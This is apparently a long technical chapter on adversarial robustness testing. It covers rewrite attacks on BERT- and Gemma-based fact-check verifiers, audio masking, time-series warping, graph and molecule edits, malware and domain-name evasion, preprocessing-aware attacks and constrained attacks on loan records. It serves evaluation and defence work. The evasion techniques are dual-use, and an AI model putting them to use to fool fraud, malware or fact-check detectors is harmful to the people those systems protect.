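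To catch such cases, Cen and colleagues break the original claim into subject, relation, object and details such as dates, then check whether each piece can still be recovered from the rewrite. Their most extreme result came from 375 false claims that a verifier built on the language model Gemma had correctly rejected. Rewrites that left out details fooled the verifier on 78.40% of these claims, but the original falsehood was still present in the rewrite of only one claim (0.27%).

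That attack deliberately weakens the claim, so a large drop is expected. For more elaborate rewrites by GPT-4.1, aimed at a verifier built on BERT, the success rate fell only from 57.10% to 51.66%. A real vulnerability can therefore remain after a proper validity check. The check can also reverse a ranking: with the same style of rewrite, a smaller model, Mistral-7B, first seemed much more dangerous than GPT-4.1, but its success rate fell from 90.03% to 15.11%.

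Ordinary similarity filters missed most of this. When GPT-4.1 left out details, its success rate against the Gemma verifier was 41.07%. A similarity filter reduced it to 40.27%, and the check on the original claim reduced it to 2.13%. The check agreed with human judges on 87.5% of 400 pairs, but the judges rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted.

Another option is to have a language model do the judging. *LBA* (2026), which covers label-only attacks on text that use few queries, includes GPT-4o's assessments of meaning and fluency alongside labels from human readers. This is cheap, but Cen and colleagues warn that such judgements can be unstable. When they had the system judge each rewrite directly, without first breaking the claim into pieces, human judges rejected about 40% of the rewrites it accepted.

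### Sound: limits based on hearing

People can't hear some sounds when louder ones are present. A tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a quieter one at 990 hertz, and a loud sound also hides quieter ones for a moment after it and, more briefly, before it. Audio engineers call this masking, and MP3 compression relies on it. An attacker can calculate how loud added noise can be in each short time slice and frequency band before a listener should notice it. A loud vowel may hide a lot of noise and a pause almost none, so a single norm bound over the whole recording would be too strict during the vowel and too loose during the pause.

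Apart from this hearing rule, the attack can work much like one on images. Each step follows the gradient, then turns down any part of the added noise that exceeds the masking limit. An attack can also combine the hearing rule with a norm. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies a masking limit with adjustable tolerance and a separate $\ell_2$ budget. In the general problem, the masking limit is a validity check and the $\ell_2$ budget is a cost.

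In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that remove background noise from speech. Listeners in earlier studies could hear noise that the masking calculation classed as inaudible, so the team lowered the noise limits by a further 12 decibels, and by more in their listening test. In that test, 15 audio researchers tried to tell attacked recordings from clean ones. They were right 59% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

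The same listeners also transcribed what they heard. They did reasonably well on the attacked recordings but could make out almost nothing in the audio the models produced from them. This is better evidence than most text studies offer, because the study tested both whether the change was hard to notice and whether the words were still intelligible. The test used only 12 pairs of clips and the three most vulnerable models, and some listeners did much better than others.

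Audio attacks tend to fail where the calculation of what listeners can hear differs from what they actually hear. To simulate playing the attack through a loudspeaker in a room, Schwarzer and colleagues had to reduce the extra margin from 12 decibels to 6, and slight crackling became audible. The attacks also needed the model's gradients and advance knowledge of the recording, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who has to disrupt live speech.

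The goal function also caused trouble, because a denoising model outputs a recording and the tester has to define what counts as a wrong one. Mean squared error, the squared difference between two recordings averaged over every instant, was a poor choice. Attacks that maximised it often made the model leave the background noise in. Schwarzer and colleagues used a standard intelligibility score instead, which worked when the aim was to make speech unintelligible. When the aim was to make the model output a chosen phrase, the score could pass 0.5 while listeners heard at most a faint robotic trace of the phrase. A tester should therefore listen to some of the outputs that score as successes before counting them.

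Another fault of mean squared error is that delaying a recording by a few milliseconds can make the error very large, although the speech is just as easy to understand.

### Time series: changes in timing

The same fault affects any series of readings taken over time, such as a heart trace or an electricity meter's record. Suppose a sensor returns the readings (0, 1, 0, 0), with a single spike. Delaying the spike by one step gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is at an $\ell_2$ distance of √2, about 1.41, from the original. Removing the spike gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which is at a distance of 1, so a slightly late heartbeat counts as a bigger change than a missing one.

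Dynamic time warping corrects this by letting one reading in a series match several neighbouring readings in the other. For series $X$ and $Z$ of length $T$, it fills in a table with

$$D_{i,j} = |X_i - Z_j| + \min(D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1}),$$

and the entry $D_{T,T}$ is the distance. Each entry adds the difference between two readings to the cheapest way of matching everything before them. In the example, the spike in one series matches the spike in the other and the zeros stretch to fit, so the late spike has a distance of 0. The missing spike still has a distance of 1 because nothing matches it.

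Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) built an attack around this measure in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*. They report that changes considered small under the usual norms could move a series further from the original, in $\ell_2$ distance, than two series from different classes were from each other. A change that large may have altered the correct label.

Computing a dynamic time warping distance takes time proportional to the square of the series' length, and the best matching between the original and altered series changes as the attack proceeds. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid recalculating it by picking a matching at random and keeping the distance under that matching within the limit. The dynamic time warping distance is the smallest over all matchings, so it must also be within the limit.

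Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that, for the same numerical limit, the warping measure permits every change that the squared $\ell_2$ distance permits, and some others. They take this as evidence that warping suits time series. The proof shows that the attack can reach changes that the older methods miss, but it doesn't solve the problem of changed labels. If a change allowed by the $\ell_2$ limit turns a healthy heart trace into an unhealthy one, the warping limit allows it too, and the tester has to lower the limit to exclude it. This may be possible while still allowing harmless delays, since Belkhouja and colleagues show a dataset in which the classes separate more cleanly under warping.

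Warping tends to discount delays that matter. In a heart trace, an unusually long gap between the signals from the upper and lower chambers can be a sign of disease, but warping treats the longer gap as a small change or none. A tester can cap how far any reading may shift in time, but someone who knows about hearts has to choose the cap.

### Graphs: links that determine the answer

A graph is a set of items and the links between them, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. The usual transformations add or remove a link, and the usual cost is the number of links changed. Whether a change is valid depends on who controls the link. A fraudster can send small payments to reputable shops to make an account look ordinary, but can't erase payments that other people have made to that account.

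Links often help determine the correct label. Suppose a model sorts accounts into two trading communities, and an account belongs to whichever community it deals with more. An account with two links to community A and one to B belongs to A. If an attacker adds two links to B, the account now belongs to B, and the model should change its answer. The same two links would not change the correct label of an account with 40 links to A and 5 to B. A budget of two links is too large for the first account and very small for the second, so a budget proportional to an account's existing number of links makes more sense.

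A small change to a molecule can change its correct label. A chemist can draw a molecule as a graph, with atoms as items and bonds as links. Leaving out hydrogen, ethanol is a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen. An attacker can turn it into dimethyl ether by removing the link between the carbons and adding one between the loose carbon and the oxygen, with hydrogen atoms filling the gaps. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C, so a model that predicts whether a substance is liquid at room temperature should give a different answer for each. Limiting the number of changed links is therefore not enough to preserve a molecule's label, and a chemist would have to specify which substitutions leave the predicted property unchanged.

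### Inputs that combine several kinds of data

Many decisions use more than one kind of input. An insurer might read a written claim, look at a photograph of the damage and check a table of past claims. Kapoor and colleagues apply the added-noise formula to text, images, video and audio alike. This is a convenient summary, but the tester still needs separate transformations for the words, the photograph and the table, and has to decide how to combine their costs.

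When an input combines text and a photograph, there is no natural way to compare the size of a three-word edit with that of a faint pattern in the image. The simplest solution is to give each part its own budget. But changes that go unnoticed in each part alone can be noticeable together, so the tester may also want to limit how many parts the attacker alters. If the threat model measures changes by the money or hours of work they require, the tester can set a single total budget.

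The validity check must also cover how the parts relate. A description of a broken headlamp and an unedited photograph of a dented door can each be plausible, but together they don't make a valid claim, and checking them separately wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The correct label may also depend on the combination. If the insurer pays only when the photograph supports the description, changing "door" to "headlamp" can turn a claim that should be paid into one that should be refused, even though each part is still plausible by itself.

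An attacker may also change one kind of data to affect how the model handles another. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish twelve such pairings among their four media and list published optimisation attacks for eight of them. In one type, the attacker changes the model's written answer by altering an image or a recording, while the accompanying text stays harmless. A test that altered only the text would miss this, so the list of transformations has to include every part of the input that the attacker can alter.

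### Whether the true label survives

For most data other than images, there is no general rule for how large a change can be before the correct label changes. Researchers often assume that a small change leaves the label the same. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey that adopts TextAttack's four parts, uses the same label, $y_{true}$, for the original and altered text. The human studies of text attacks show how often that assumption can be false.

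Software can't fully solve the problem of labeling changed objects. A program that always gave the correct label would be a perfect classifier, and the owner could use it in place of the model under test. The tester's task is somewhat easier than classification, because the tester knows the original's label and only has to decide whether a particular edit changes it. Cen and colleagues' check, for example, only has to determine whether the old claim is still there, not whether it is true. But this rule is specific to fact-checking, and a tester working with heart traces would need a different one.

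If people can recognise the label, they can review a sample of the objects that fooled the model. Suppose an attack fools a model on 300 of 1,000 objects, and experts who check 100 of the 300 find that 60 kept their label. The best estimate of the true success rate is then 18% instead of 30%, plus or minus about three percentage points. The experts should also see some unaltered objects without knowing which they are. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks didn't cause every disagreement on the altered ones.

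The check also matters if the owner plans to repair the model by training it on the successful attacks. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's altered reviews to a classifier's training data, each with its original label, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. When they added the 825 reviews that the stricter attack produced, accuracy rose slightly. The two sets differ in size as well as quality, so size may explain part of the difference, but the result is what one would expect if many of the labels on TextFooler's reviews were wrong.

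Reviewing a sample doesn't work for loans, because the correct label depends on whether the applicant would repay, and an expert can't tell that from a form. The bank may not find out for years, and it never finds out about the people it refuses. The assessor therefore has to allow only transformations whose effect on the label is known in advance. An applicant who moves debt to her brother for a month still owes the same money, so if the bank was right to refuse her before, it is right to refuse her afterwards. Actually repaying the debt could change the correct label, so the assessor should leave that transformation out or count it separately.

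## Choosing the point in the pipeline at which inputs are altered

The bank's tester can alter the application form and run it through the whole pipeline, or skip the form and alter the feature vector just before it reaches the model. Altering the vector is faster, and standard attacks work on it because it is a list of numbers. But, as with Counterfit's attacks, the altered vector may not match any application that a person could submit. Altering the form avoids this problem, but every trial has to run through the whole pipeline, and someone has to write the edits.

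Altering the feature vector can be much faster than altering the original input. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed attacks on a detector of malicious Windows programs. Projected gradient descent on the feature vector took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which edits the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 examples would take 3 seconds with projected gradient descent and about 19 hours with AIMED. The gap was much smaller for text and network traffic, where realistic attacks took about four to eight times as long as unrealistic ones.

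### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Write $\varphi$ for feature extraction, so that the object $z$ gives the feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$, and count any decision threshold as part of the model $F$. The pipeline is then $P(z) = F(\varphi(z))$. A feature-level attack finds a change $d$ for which $F(x + d)$ is wrong. To make use of it, an attacker needs an object $z'$ that satisfies

$$\varphi(z') = x + d.$$

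Finding $z'$ is the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize it in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, with software as their main example. An object with the required features may not exist, and even if one does, the attacker may have no practical way to construct it.

The difficulty depends on $\varphi$. If preprocessing only rescales pixels, the tester can reverse it. The tester can't reverse the debt ratio, because many combinations of debt and income give 0.5, but can differentiate it. At our applicant's figures, removing 1,000 pounds of debt raises the score by 0.075, while adding 1,000 pounds of income raises it by only about 0.037, so the tester should edit the debt entry on the form.

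When the input is software, the tester usually cannot invert or differentiate $\varphi$. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, 2023) attacked systems that estimate whether two pieces of machine code came from the same source. They edited the code itself, inserting instructions into branches that never run. Their best attacks made a function look like a chosen, unrelated one in 36.6% to 83.43% of cases, depending on the system.

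### Constraints on altered objects

Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints on attacks that alter objects. The attacker must be able to carry out the transformations. The altered object must keep what the attacker needs from the original, so malware must still do harm and the loan must still go to our applicant. The object must also look plausible to a person inspecting it. Finally, the alterations must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or a tool that deletes code that never runs.

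The permitted transformations are already a separate item in the general problem, and the other three constraints belong in the validity check. One that is easy to forget is that the changes must survive preprocessing. Capozzi and colleagues did not try to disguise their unused branches, so a pipeline that removed such code could undo the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues count an altered object as surviving preprocessing only if preprocessing leaves it completely unchanged. An attack can succeed without meeting this condition, because the model may still get the object wrong after a filter changes it. The tester can find out whether an attack succeeds by running each altered object through the real pipeline and checking the final decision.

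### Side-effect features

Suppose our applicant wants to cut her debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.425. In the feature vector, the change $d = (-0.075, 0)$ raises her score from −0.2 to 0.025, which is enough for approval. To make this change on the form, she gets a friend's company to certify that it has just hired her at about 47,100 pounds. Her debt ratio falls as planned, but her time in the job falls from four years to zero, which lowers the second feature from 0.4 to 0. Her score drops to −0.775, and the bank refuses her by a wider margin than before.

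Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They write them as a vector $\eta$, here (0, −0.4), so the altered object's features are $x + d + \eta$. Side effects come from the rules a real object must satisfy, not from the gradient, so they can help or hinder the attacker.

Side effects are harder to predict in software. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Android apps by copying pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. A feature might record that an app contains a particular screen. To add that feature, the attack has to copy the command that opens the screen, the screen's own code and the statements that prepare its inputs, and each of these can add further features. The same insertion can also have different side effects in different apps. Even so, the attack evaded both the detector and a version hardened against evasion, typically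 taking a few minutes per app.

A tester who starts from a feature-level attack should aim well past the decision threshold, because side effects can easily push a vector that barely crosses it back over.

Feature-level attacks also provide a preliminary test that takes little effort. The features of real objects must obey certain rules. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no feature vector allowed by those rules fools the model, no real object will either. But a failed search doesn't prove that there is no such vector, and the test is invalid if the tester adds a norm bound that the attacker doesn't have to respect.

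The reverse holds only if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change on a real object. If the attacker can do this for only some features, the tester can restrict the attack to those.

### Four remedies and where they fail

One remedy is to run the real preprocessing step to get the model's output, but calculate the gradient using a differentiable approximation of that step. Suppose the bank rounds the debt ratio to the nearest 0.05. The true gradient is zero except at the jumps. An approximation that ignores the rounding gives a gradient of −3, which correctly indicates that a lower ratio helps.

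The approximation has to be close to the real step, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, and small differences can matter. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an attempt to get past JPEG compression by approximating it. At the most favourable of four compression settings, targeted attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time without the approximation and 20.5% with it. Other researchers have since used a differentiable version of JPEG successfully, so the problem was probably that particular approximation. It is hard to see what a good approximation would be for a step that looks up a job title or counts the libraries a program imports.

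Another remedy is to convert the pipeline to tensor operations, the array calculations that neural network software can differentiate automatically. This works well for smooth arithmetic such as division and scaling, and lets the tester calculate one gradient from the score back to the amounts on the form. But conversion doesn't smooth a step that has jumps, so a converted tree ensemble is no easier to attack with gradients unless the tester also softens its splits, which turns it into a stand-in. The tester should also check that the converted pipeline makes the same decisions as the original.

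Searching over objects needs neither a gradient nor an inverse. The tester edits the object, runs the pipeline and keeps the edits that help the attack, so the results include any side effects of the edits. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on tabular models, reports that no known general technique generates such attacks across domains. Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit comes close, but its users still have to define the transformations for unusual kinds of object.

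There can also be too many possible edits to try them all. Capozzi and colleagues cite 3,684 instruction variants for common desktop processors, so ten places to insert an instruction would give 36,840 options at each step. They narrowed the search by favouring instructions similar to ones that had already helped, though this can miss edits that work.

The last remedy is to project a feature-level attack back onto objects by finding a vector that fools the model, then searching for the object whose features are closest to it. In Eykholt and colleagues' test on domain names, this cut the success rate of their most thorough search from 85% to 56% and raised the time per name from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds. They think some of the target vectors matched no possible domain name. The feature-level attack may also waste effort on changes that are lost in the projection, while a direct search tries only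 real names.

### Preprocessing that hides small changes

Suppose the bank rounds income down to the nearest 1,000 pounds. If an attacker running a decision-based attack tries incomes of 40,200, 40,400 and 40,600, she gets the same answer each time and learns nothing, because all three are rounded to 40,000. If she knows about the rounding, she tries 41,000 next.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect on an image classifier. HopSkipJump needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.6 to fool the classifier alone. When the pipeline first shrank images from 1,024 pixels across to 224 by keeping selected pixels, the attack needed a change of 16.5. Only about one pixel in 21 reached the classifier, so most of the change was wasted. The researchers tuned the attacks' settings for each case, so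 poor tuning doesn't explain the gap. One attack's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, short of the results of attacks that accounted for the preprocessing.

One solution for resizing is to shrink the image first and attack the small version. A formula then gives the full-size image closest to the original among those that shrink to the attacked version. This brought the average change down to 3.7, almost the same as with no preprocessing.

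The method works only if applying the preprocessing twice has the same effect as applying it once and its output can vary continuously. Rounding fails the second condition. For rounding and JPEG compression, Sitawarin and colleagues instead preprocess each query before sending it and use a differentiable approximation of the preprocessing to carry the estimated gradient back to the original image. With strong JPEG compression, this cut the average change to the image from 9.2 to 1.5.

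Combinations of steps were harder to attack. For a pipeline that resized, cropped and compressed images, the new method cut the change needed for a targeted attack from 283.1 to 153.7, but the same attack needed only 19.1 with no preprocessing. Tests of a long pipeline can therefore understate its vulnerability even when the tester knows every step.

The bank's tester can read the code to learn the preprocessing, and an outsider can sometimes discover it by guessing. Sitawarin and colleagues find two almost identical images that get different labels, then alter both in ways that would make no difference if the guess were right. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably correct. This took about 50 queries for common resizing methods and 632 on average when the image size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels.

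*From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that bit squeezing, median smoothing and JPEG filtering made most black-box attacks on images ineffective, even at mild settings. It attributes this to attacks that stop adding noise soon after the label changes, so a filter can easily reverse the result. An attack designed with the filter in mind might not have this weakness, which casts doubt on claims that simple filters protect a model. The tester should try such an attack before crediting the filter with making the model robust.

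### Evidence from training on altered inputs

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Several studies have used it to compare altering feature vectors with altering the objects themselves. If altered feature vectors resemble what real attackers can produce, training on them should protect the model against altered objects.

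Eykholt and colleagues compared training on altered names with training on altered feature vectors, using a small neural network that detects domain names generated by malware. The network reads a feature vector of 20 numbers computed from each name. After ordinary training, it classified 92% of unaltered names and 19% of altered names correctly. Training on feature vectors altered by projected gradient descent raised accuracy on altered names to 29% but lowered accuracy on unaltered names to 82%. Training on altered names raised accuracy on altered names to 45% and left accuracy on unaltered names at 92%.

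This is one experiment on one classifier, and the same toolkit produced the altered names for both training and testing, which favours the model trained on them. That advantage could explain part of the gap between 29% and 45%, but not why training on altered vectors lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. That drop may have occurred because the network learned to handle vectors that no domain name produces.

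Dyrmishi and colleagues made similar comparisons for text, network traffic and malware, with very different results. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of altered inputs that the model classified correctly.

| Inputs, and attack used in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names, character edits (Eykholt and colleagues) | 19 | 29 | 45 |
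| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Traffic from the Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on unrealistic vectors worked perfectly against the realistic attack. None of these vectors satisfied the rules of the data, such as that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved the examples in nearly the same direction and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. Training on the unrealistic examples therefore also protected the feature that the realistic attack used.

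In the malware test, the two kinds of attack moved the examples in quite different directions, and AIMED moved them much further. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. The text results fell in between, with similar directions but a smaller range for the unrealistic examples, which contained misspelled words.

The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody altered actual network traffic. FENCE, the realistic attack in that test, also alters feature vectors, though it keeps them within the rules. On two other botnets, the models resisted most FENCE attacks even before hardening. In the malware comparison, the target was a random forest, but the projected gradient descent examples came from a neural network trained as a substitute. A poor match between the two models could explain why those examples didn't help. But examples from a separate method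 that doesn't need gradients didn't help either, even when they satisfied the known rules for the features.

TextFooler is also doubtful as a realistic attack, because its edits often change a text's meaning. In the text results, training on word swaps protects against word swaps better than training on typing errors does, but the results don't measure how well either protects against rewrites that keep the original meaning.

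A later study of malware also supports training on feasible changes. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model architecture used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did when it ran, and their system alters these reports only in ways that a modified program could cause. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. The study doesn't replicate either earlier experiment, and the near-zero rate applies only to the kinds of change the researchers defined. They also warn that adversarial training can make a model weaker against other attacks.

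Their method also shows that the tester can alter inputs at an intermediate point in the pipeline. Editing the report avoids building and running a new program for every trial, but the tester must know which reports a real program could produce.

### A rule for choosing

The tester should count successes at the point the attacker controls. The loan applicant controls the form, while a partner company that sends the bank ready-made feature vectors controls the vectors. For sensors, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise treats an attacker who compromises the camera, and so acts before any filtering, as more realistic than one who alters the classifier's input directly.

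If the tester can turn every permitted feature change into an object, it makes sense to attack the feature vector, build the corresponding object and run it through the full pipeline. Otherwise, a feature-level attack can suggest which features to target, but the main search should be over objects. If searching over objects is too slow, the tester can report the feature-level result as a possible weakness, but not as the attacker's success rate.

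Using a surrogate model is another reason to alter inputs at or near their raw form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that altered raw images often worked on other image classifiers, while attacks that altered the classifiers' internal layers rarely did. Separately trained networks can represent the same image differently in those layers. The finding applies less to a bank's feature vector if the surrogate uses the same feature definitions as the bank's model.

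A small batch of unrealistic examples is worth trying for hardening a model because it takes little computation to generate. The tester should retrain the model on the batch, then attack it with realistic objects. If robust accuracy doesn't improve, Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that generating more examples of the same kind won't help.

Several signs suggest that the tester chose the wrong point:

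- The success rate falls sharply when the tester builds real objects from the altered vectors and runs them through the pipeline.
- Extracting features from a rebuilt object gives a vector far from the one the attack produced.
- Many different edits give exactly the same score, which suggests that preprocessing is removing them, although a tree ensemble can behave in the same way without any preprocessing.
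- The attack becomes much stronger when the tester removes a resizing, rounding or filtering step.
- A hardened model resists altered vectors but still fails on altered objects.

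## Setting the rules for valid changes to tabular records

The tester has to write rules for valid changes to each column so that an attack on the bank's feature vectors doesn't produce impossible records.

### The rules for one loan record

Suppose another applicant rents her home and has two children. The bank's record of her has nine columns, and its software rescales each one to run from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each rescaled value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. Her score is −0.4, and the bank approves applicants who score 0 or above. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 changes the value in every column by 5% of that column's range, in the direction that raises her score.

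| Column and range | Weight | Original | Rule | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, 0–10,000 pounds | +4 | 3,000 | Stays in range | 3,500 |
| Annual income, 0–120,000 pounds | −1 | 36,000 | Twelve times monthly income | 30,000 |
| Children, 0–10 | −1 | 2 | Whole number | 1.5 |
| Rent paid on time, 0–100% | +1 | 98% | Stays in range | 103% |
| Home: rents, owns, lives with family | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | One entry is 1, the others are 0 | 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 |
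| Earlier applications to this bank, 0–20 | −1 | 3 | May only rise | 2 |
| Defaults on her credit file, 0–20 | −3 | 1 | She can't change it | 0 |

The score rises by 0.625 to 0.225, and the model approves her. Only the new monthly income obeys its rule.

Annual income is always twelve times monthly income in the training data, so the two rescaled columns are identical and only the sum of their weights affects the model's predictions on that data. This is how annual income can have a negative weight. The attack moves the two incomes in opposite directions.

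The three home columns are a one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. If the attack clips −0.05 to 0, the entries become 0.95, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 1, so they would pass a check on the total alone.

Writing $x$ for the original record and $x'$ for the altered one, four of the rules are

$$x'_{\text{annual}} = 12\,x'_{\text{monthly}}, \qquad h'_1 + h'_2 + h'_3 = 1 \text{ with each } h'_i \in \{0,1\},$$

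$$x'_{\text{applications}} \geq x_{\text{applications}}, \qquad x'_{\text{defaults}} = x_{\text{defaults}}.$$

A program can check the first two using only the altered record, but it also needs the original to check the last two. For example, a record with two earlier applications and no defaults is ordinary in itself but impossible for this applicant.

The best she can do within the same limit is raise her monthly income to 3,500 and her annual income to 42,000, and claim to have paid all her rent on time. That adds 0.17, and the bank still refuses her, so the first attack succeeded only because it made impossible changes.

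The norm bound also excludes a change that the rules allow. If she claims to own her home, two entries change by 1 each, which is twenty times the limit. Her score rises from −0.4 to 0.6.

### Importance, cost and typicality

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the norm bound, all of which measure how hard or risky a change is. The tester still needs rules to determine which changes are possible.

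LowProFool, ART's one attack designed for tables, weights the change by the importance of each column. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, assume that a loan officer looks hard at a few columns, such as income, and skims the rest. If $r$ is the change and $v$ lists the importance of each column, the attack tries to keep

$$\lVert v \odot r \rVert$$

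small while pushing the model towards the wanted answer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying column by column. In their illustration, it is safer to lie about the number of pets than about salary.

LowProFool fooled a neural network almost 95% of the time on three credit datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. DeepFool, an attack designed for images, succeeded nearly every time. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in $\ell_2$ distance, but smaller when weighted by importance. This is weak evidence that the changes would escape notice, because the researchers judged the attack by the same weighted measure it minimised, and no loan officer looked at the records. Correlation with the outcome is also a doubtful guide to what an expert checks, because a bank may routinely check a weakly correlated column if it is easy to look up. The experiments treated whole numbers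 as continuous and dropped unordered categories, so they don't test the most awkward rules in the loan record.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace size with money. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201 in a fraudulent payment is imperceptible, and whether anyone should care. In their first version of the problem, the attacker has a fixed budget. In the second, she attacks only if the profit is large enough:

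$$g(x) - c(x, x') \geq \tau,$$

where $g$ is the gain from a successful attack, $c$ is its cost and $\tau$ is the smallest profit worth having.

For a dataset of home loans, they price a new email address at 10 cents, a phone number at $10 and a forged diploma at $1,000. Having a friend sign over a car for the duration of the application costs $100. Each extra dollar of income costs a dollar. Raising a credit score means paying someone with a perfect score to share a line of credit. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.5 to 0.75.

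Their attack tries every permitted change to a single column, makes the one that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats. It needs scores but no gradients, so it works on boosted trees. For our applicant, suppose that papers showing she owns a home cost 100 pounds, in line with their price for temporary ownership. The score then rises by 0.01 per pound spent. Getting approved through income alone takes an extra 16,000 pounds a year, which raises the score by only 0.000025 per pound, so the attack would use the papers. Income would also be hard for the attack to change because changing monthly income alone breaks the twelve-times rule. The tester would have to let the attack change both income columns in a single move.

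Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the columns that an attacker can change as independent. They say they left out columns with mutual dependencies, but six of the loan columns record whether the applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in the same region or city. Going by the column names, an attack could put two addresses in different regions while leaving them in the same city.

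The results on card fraud are more convincing. The attacker could change only three features: the email domain for 20 cents, the device type for 10 cents and the card type for $20. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45% of the transactions that the models had classified correctly, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Changing the card type exceeded that budget, so each successful attack cost at most 30 cents. With a budget of $30, the success rate rose to 57%. The attack usually found the cheapest change that worked. Its median cost equalled the minimum, but its average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much as necessary.

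An attacker's gain is harder to estimate than the cost. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as gain, which gave an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000. That makes sense for a fraudster who disappears with the money. Someone who intends to repay gains much less, perhaps the difference between this bank's interest rate and a worse one, and might not find the same attack worthwhile. The prices are also rough estimates. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, but a bank that sets the bound too high will think its model is safer than it is.

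They also measured how much the models depended on columns that an attacker could change, by replacing those columns with zeros. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where guessing gives 50%. On a dataset of Twitter bots, accuracy hardly changed. The bank could run this test before any attack, since similar accuracy without the editable columns would show that the model doesn't depend on them.

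The third replacement is to check whether the altered record looks like real data. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) train regression models to predict dependent columns from the others. When an attack changes someone's weight, for instance, it can recalculate their body mass index. The method requires that the dependencies aren't circular. Itzhakev and colleagues then compare the altered record with genuine records in the class the model now assigns it to. A refused applicant's record with two altered numbers may look ordinary among all applicants but strange among approved ones.

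This comparison is useful if the bank runs a similar check, or if its staff would notice an odd application. It can still accept impossible changes, such as removing the default from our applicant's credit file, and reject possible ones, because some honest applicants are unusual. A regression model only estimates values, so it might predict an annual income of 41,900 pounds when the rule requires exactly 42,000.

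### How attacks keep to the rules

The tester can run an ordinary attack and then repair the result. For our applicant, the repair rounds the number of children back to 2, makes her a renter again, restores the two credit-history columns, cuts the rent figure to 100% and recalculates annual income from monthly income. The repaired record scores −0.23, so the bank refuses it. The repair moved the score back across the threshold largely because the attack had chosen its changes as if each column could change separately. CaFA, the attack on tabular models mentioned earlier, also repairs after attacking, but does so more carefully, by projecting each finished example onto rules found in the data.

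Repairing the record after every step works better, because each new gradient then starts from a possible record. Simonetto and colleagues do this in Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent, or CAPGD. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, give its update as

$$x^{t+1} = R\big(\Pi(x^t + \eta^t \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L^*))\big).$$

The expression inside $R$ is an ordinary step of projected gradient descent, with step size $\eta^t$ and projection $\Pi$. $R$ then repairs the resulting record. The attack adjusts the step size according to its progress.

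CAPGD also uses penalties. $L^*$ is the model's error minus a penalty for each broken rule, so its gradient points away from violations. A natural penalty for the income rule is the gap between annual income and twelve times monthly income, which is 12,000 pounds in the first attack on our applicant. A large increase in the model's error can outweigh the penalty for a small violation, which is one reason to repair violations as well.

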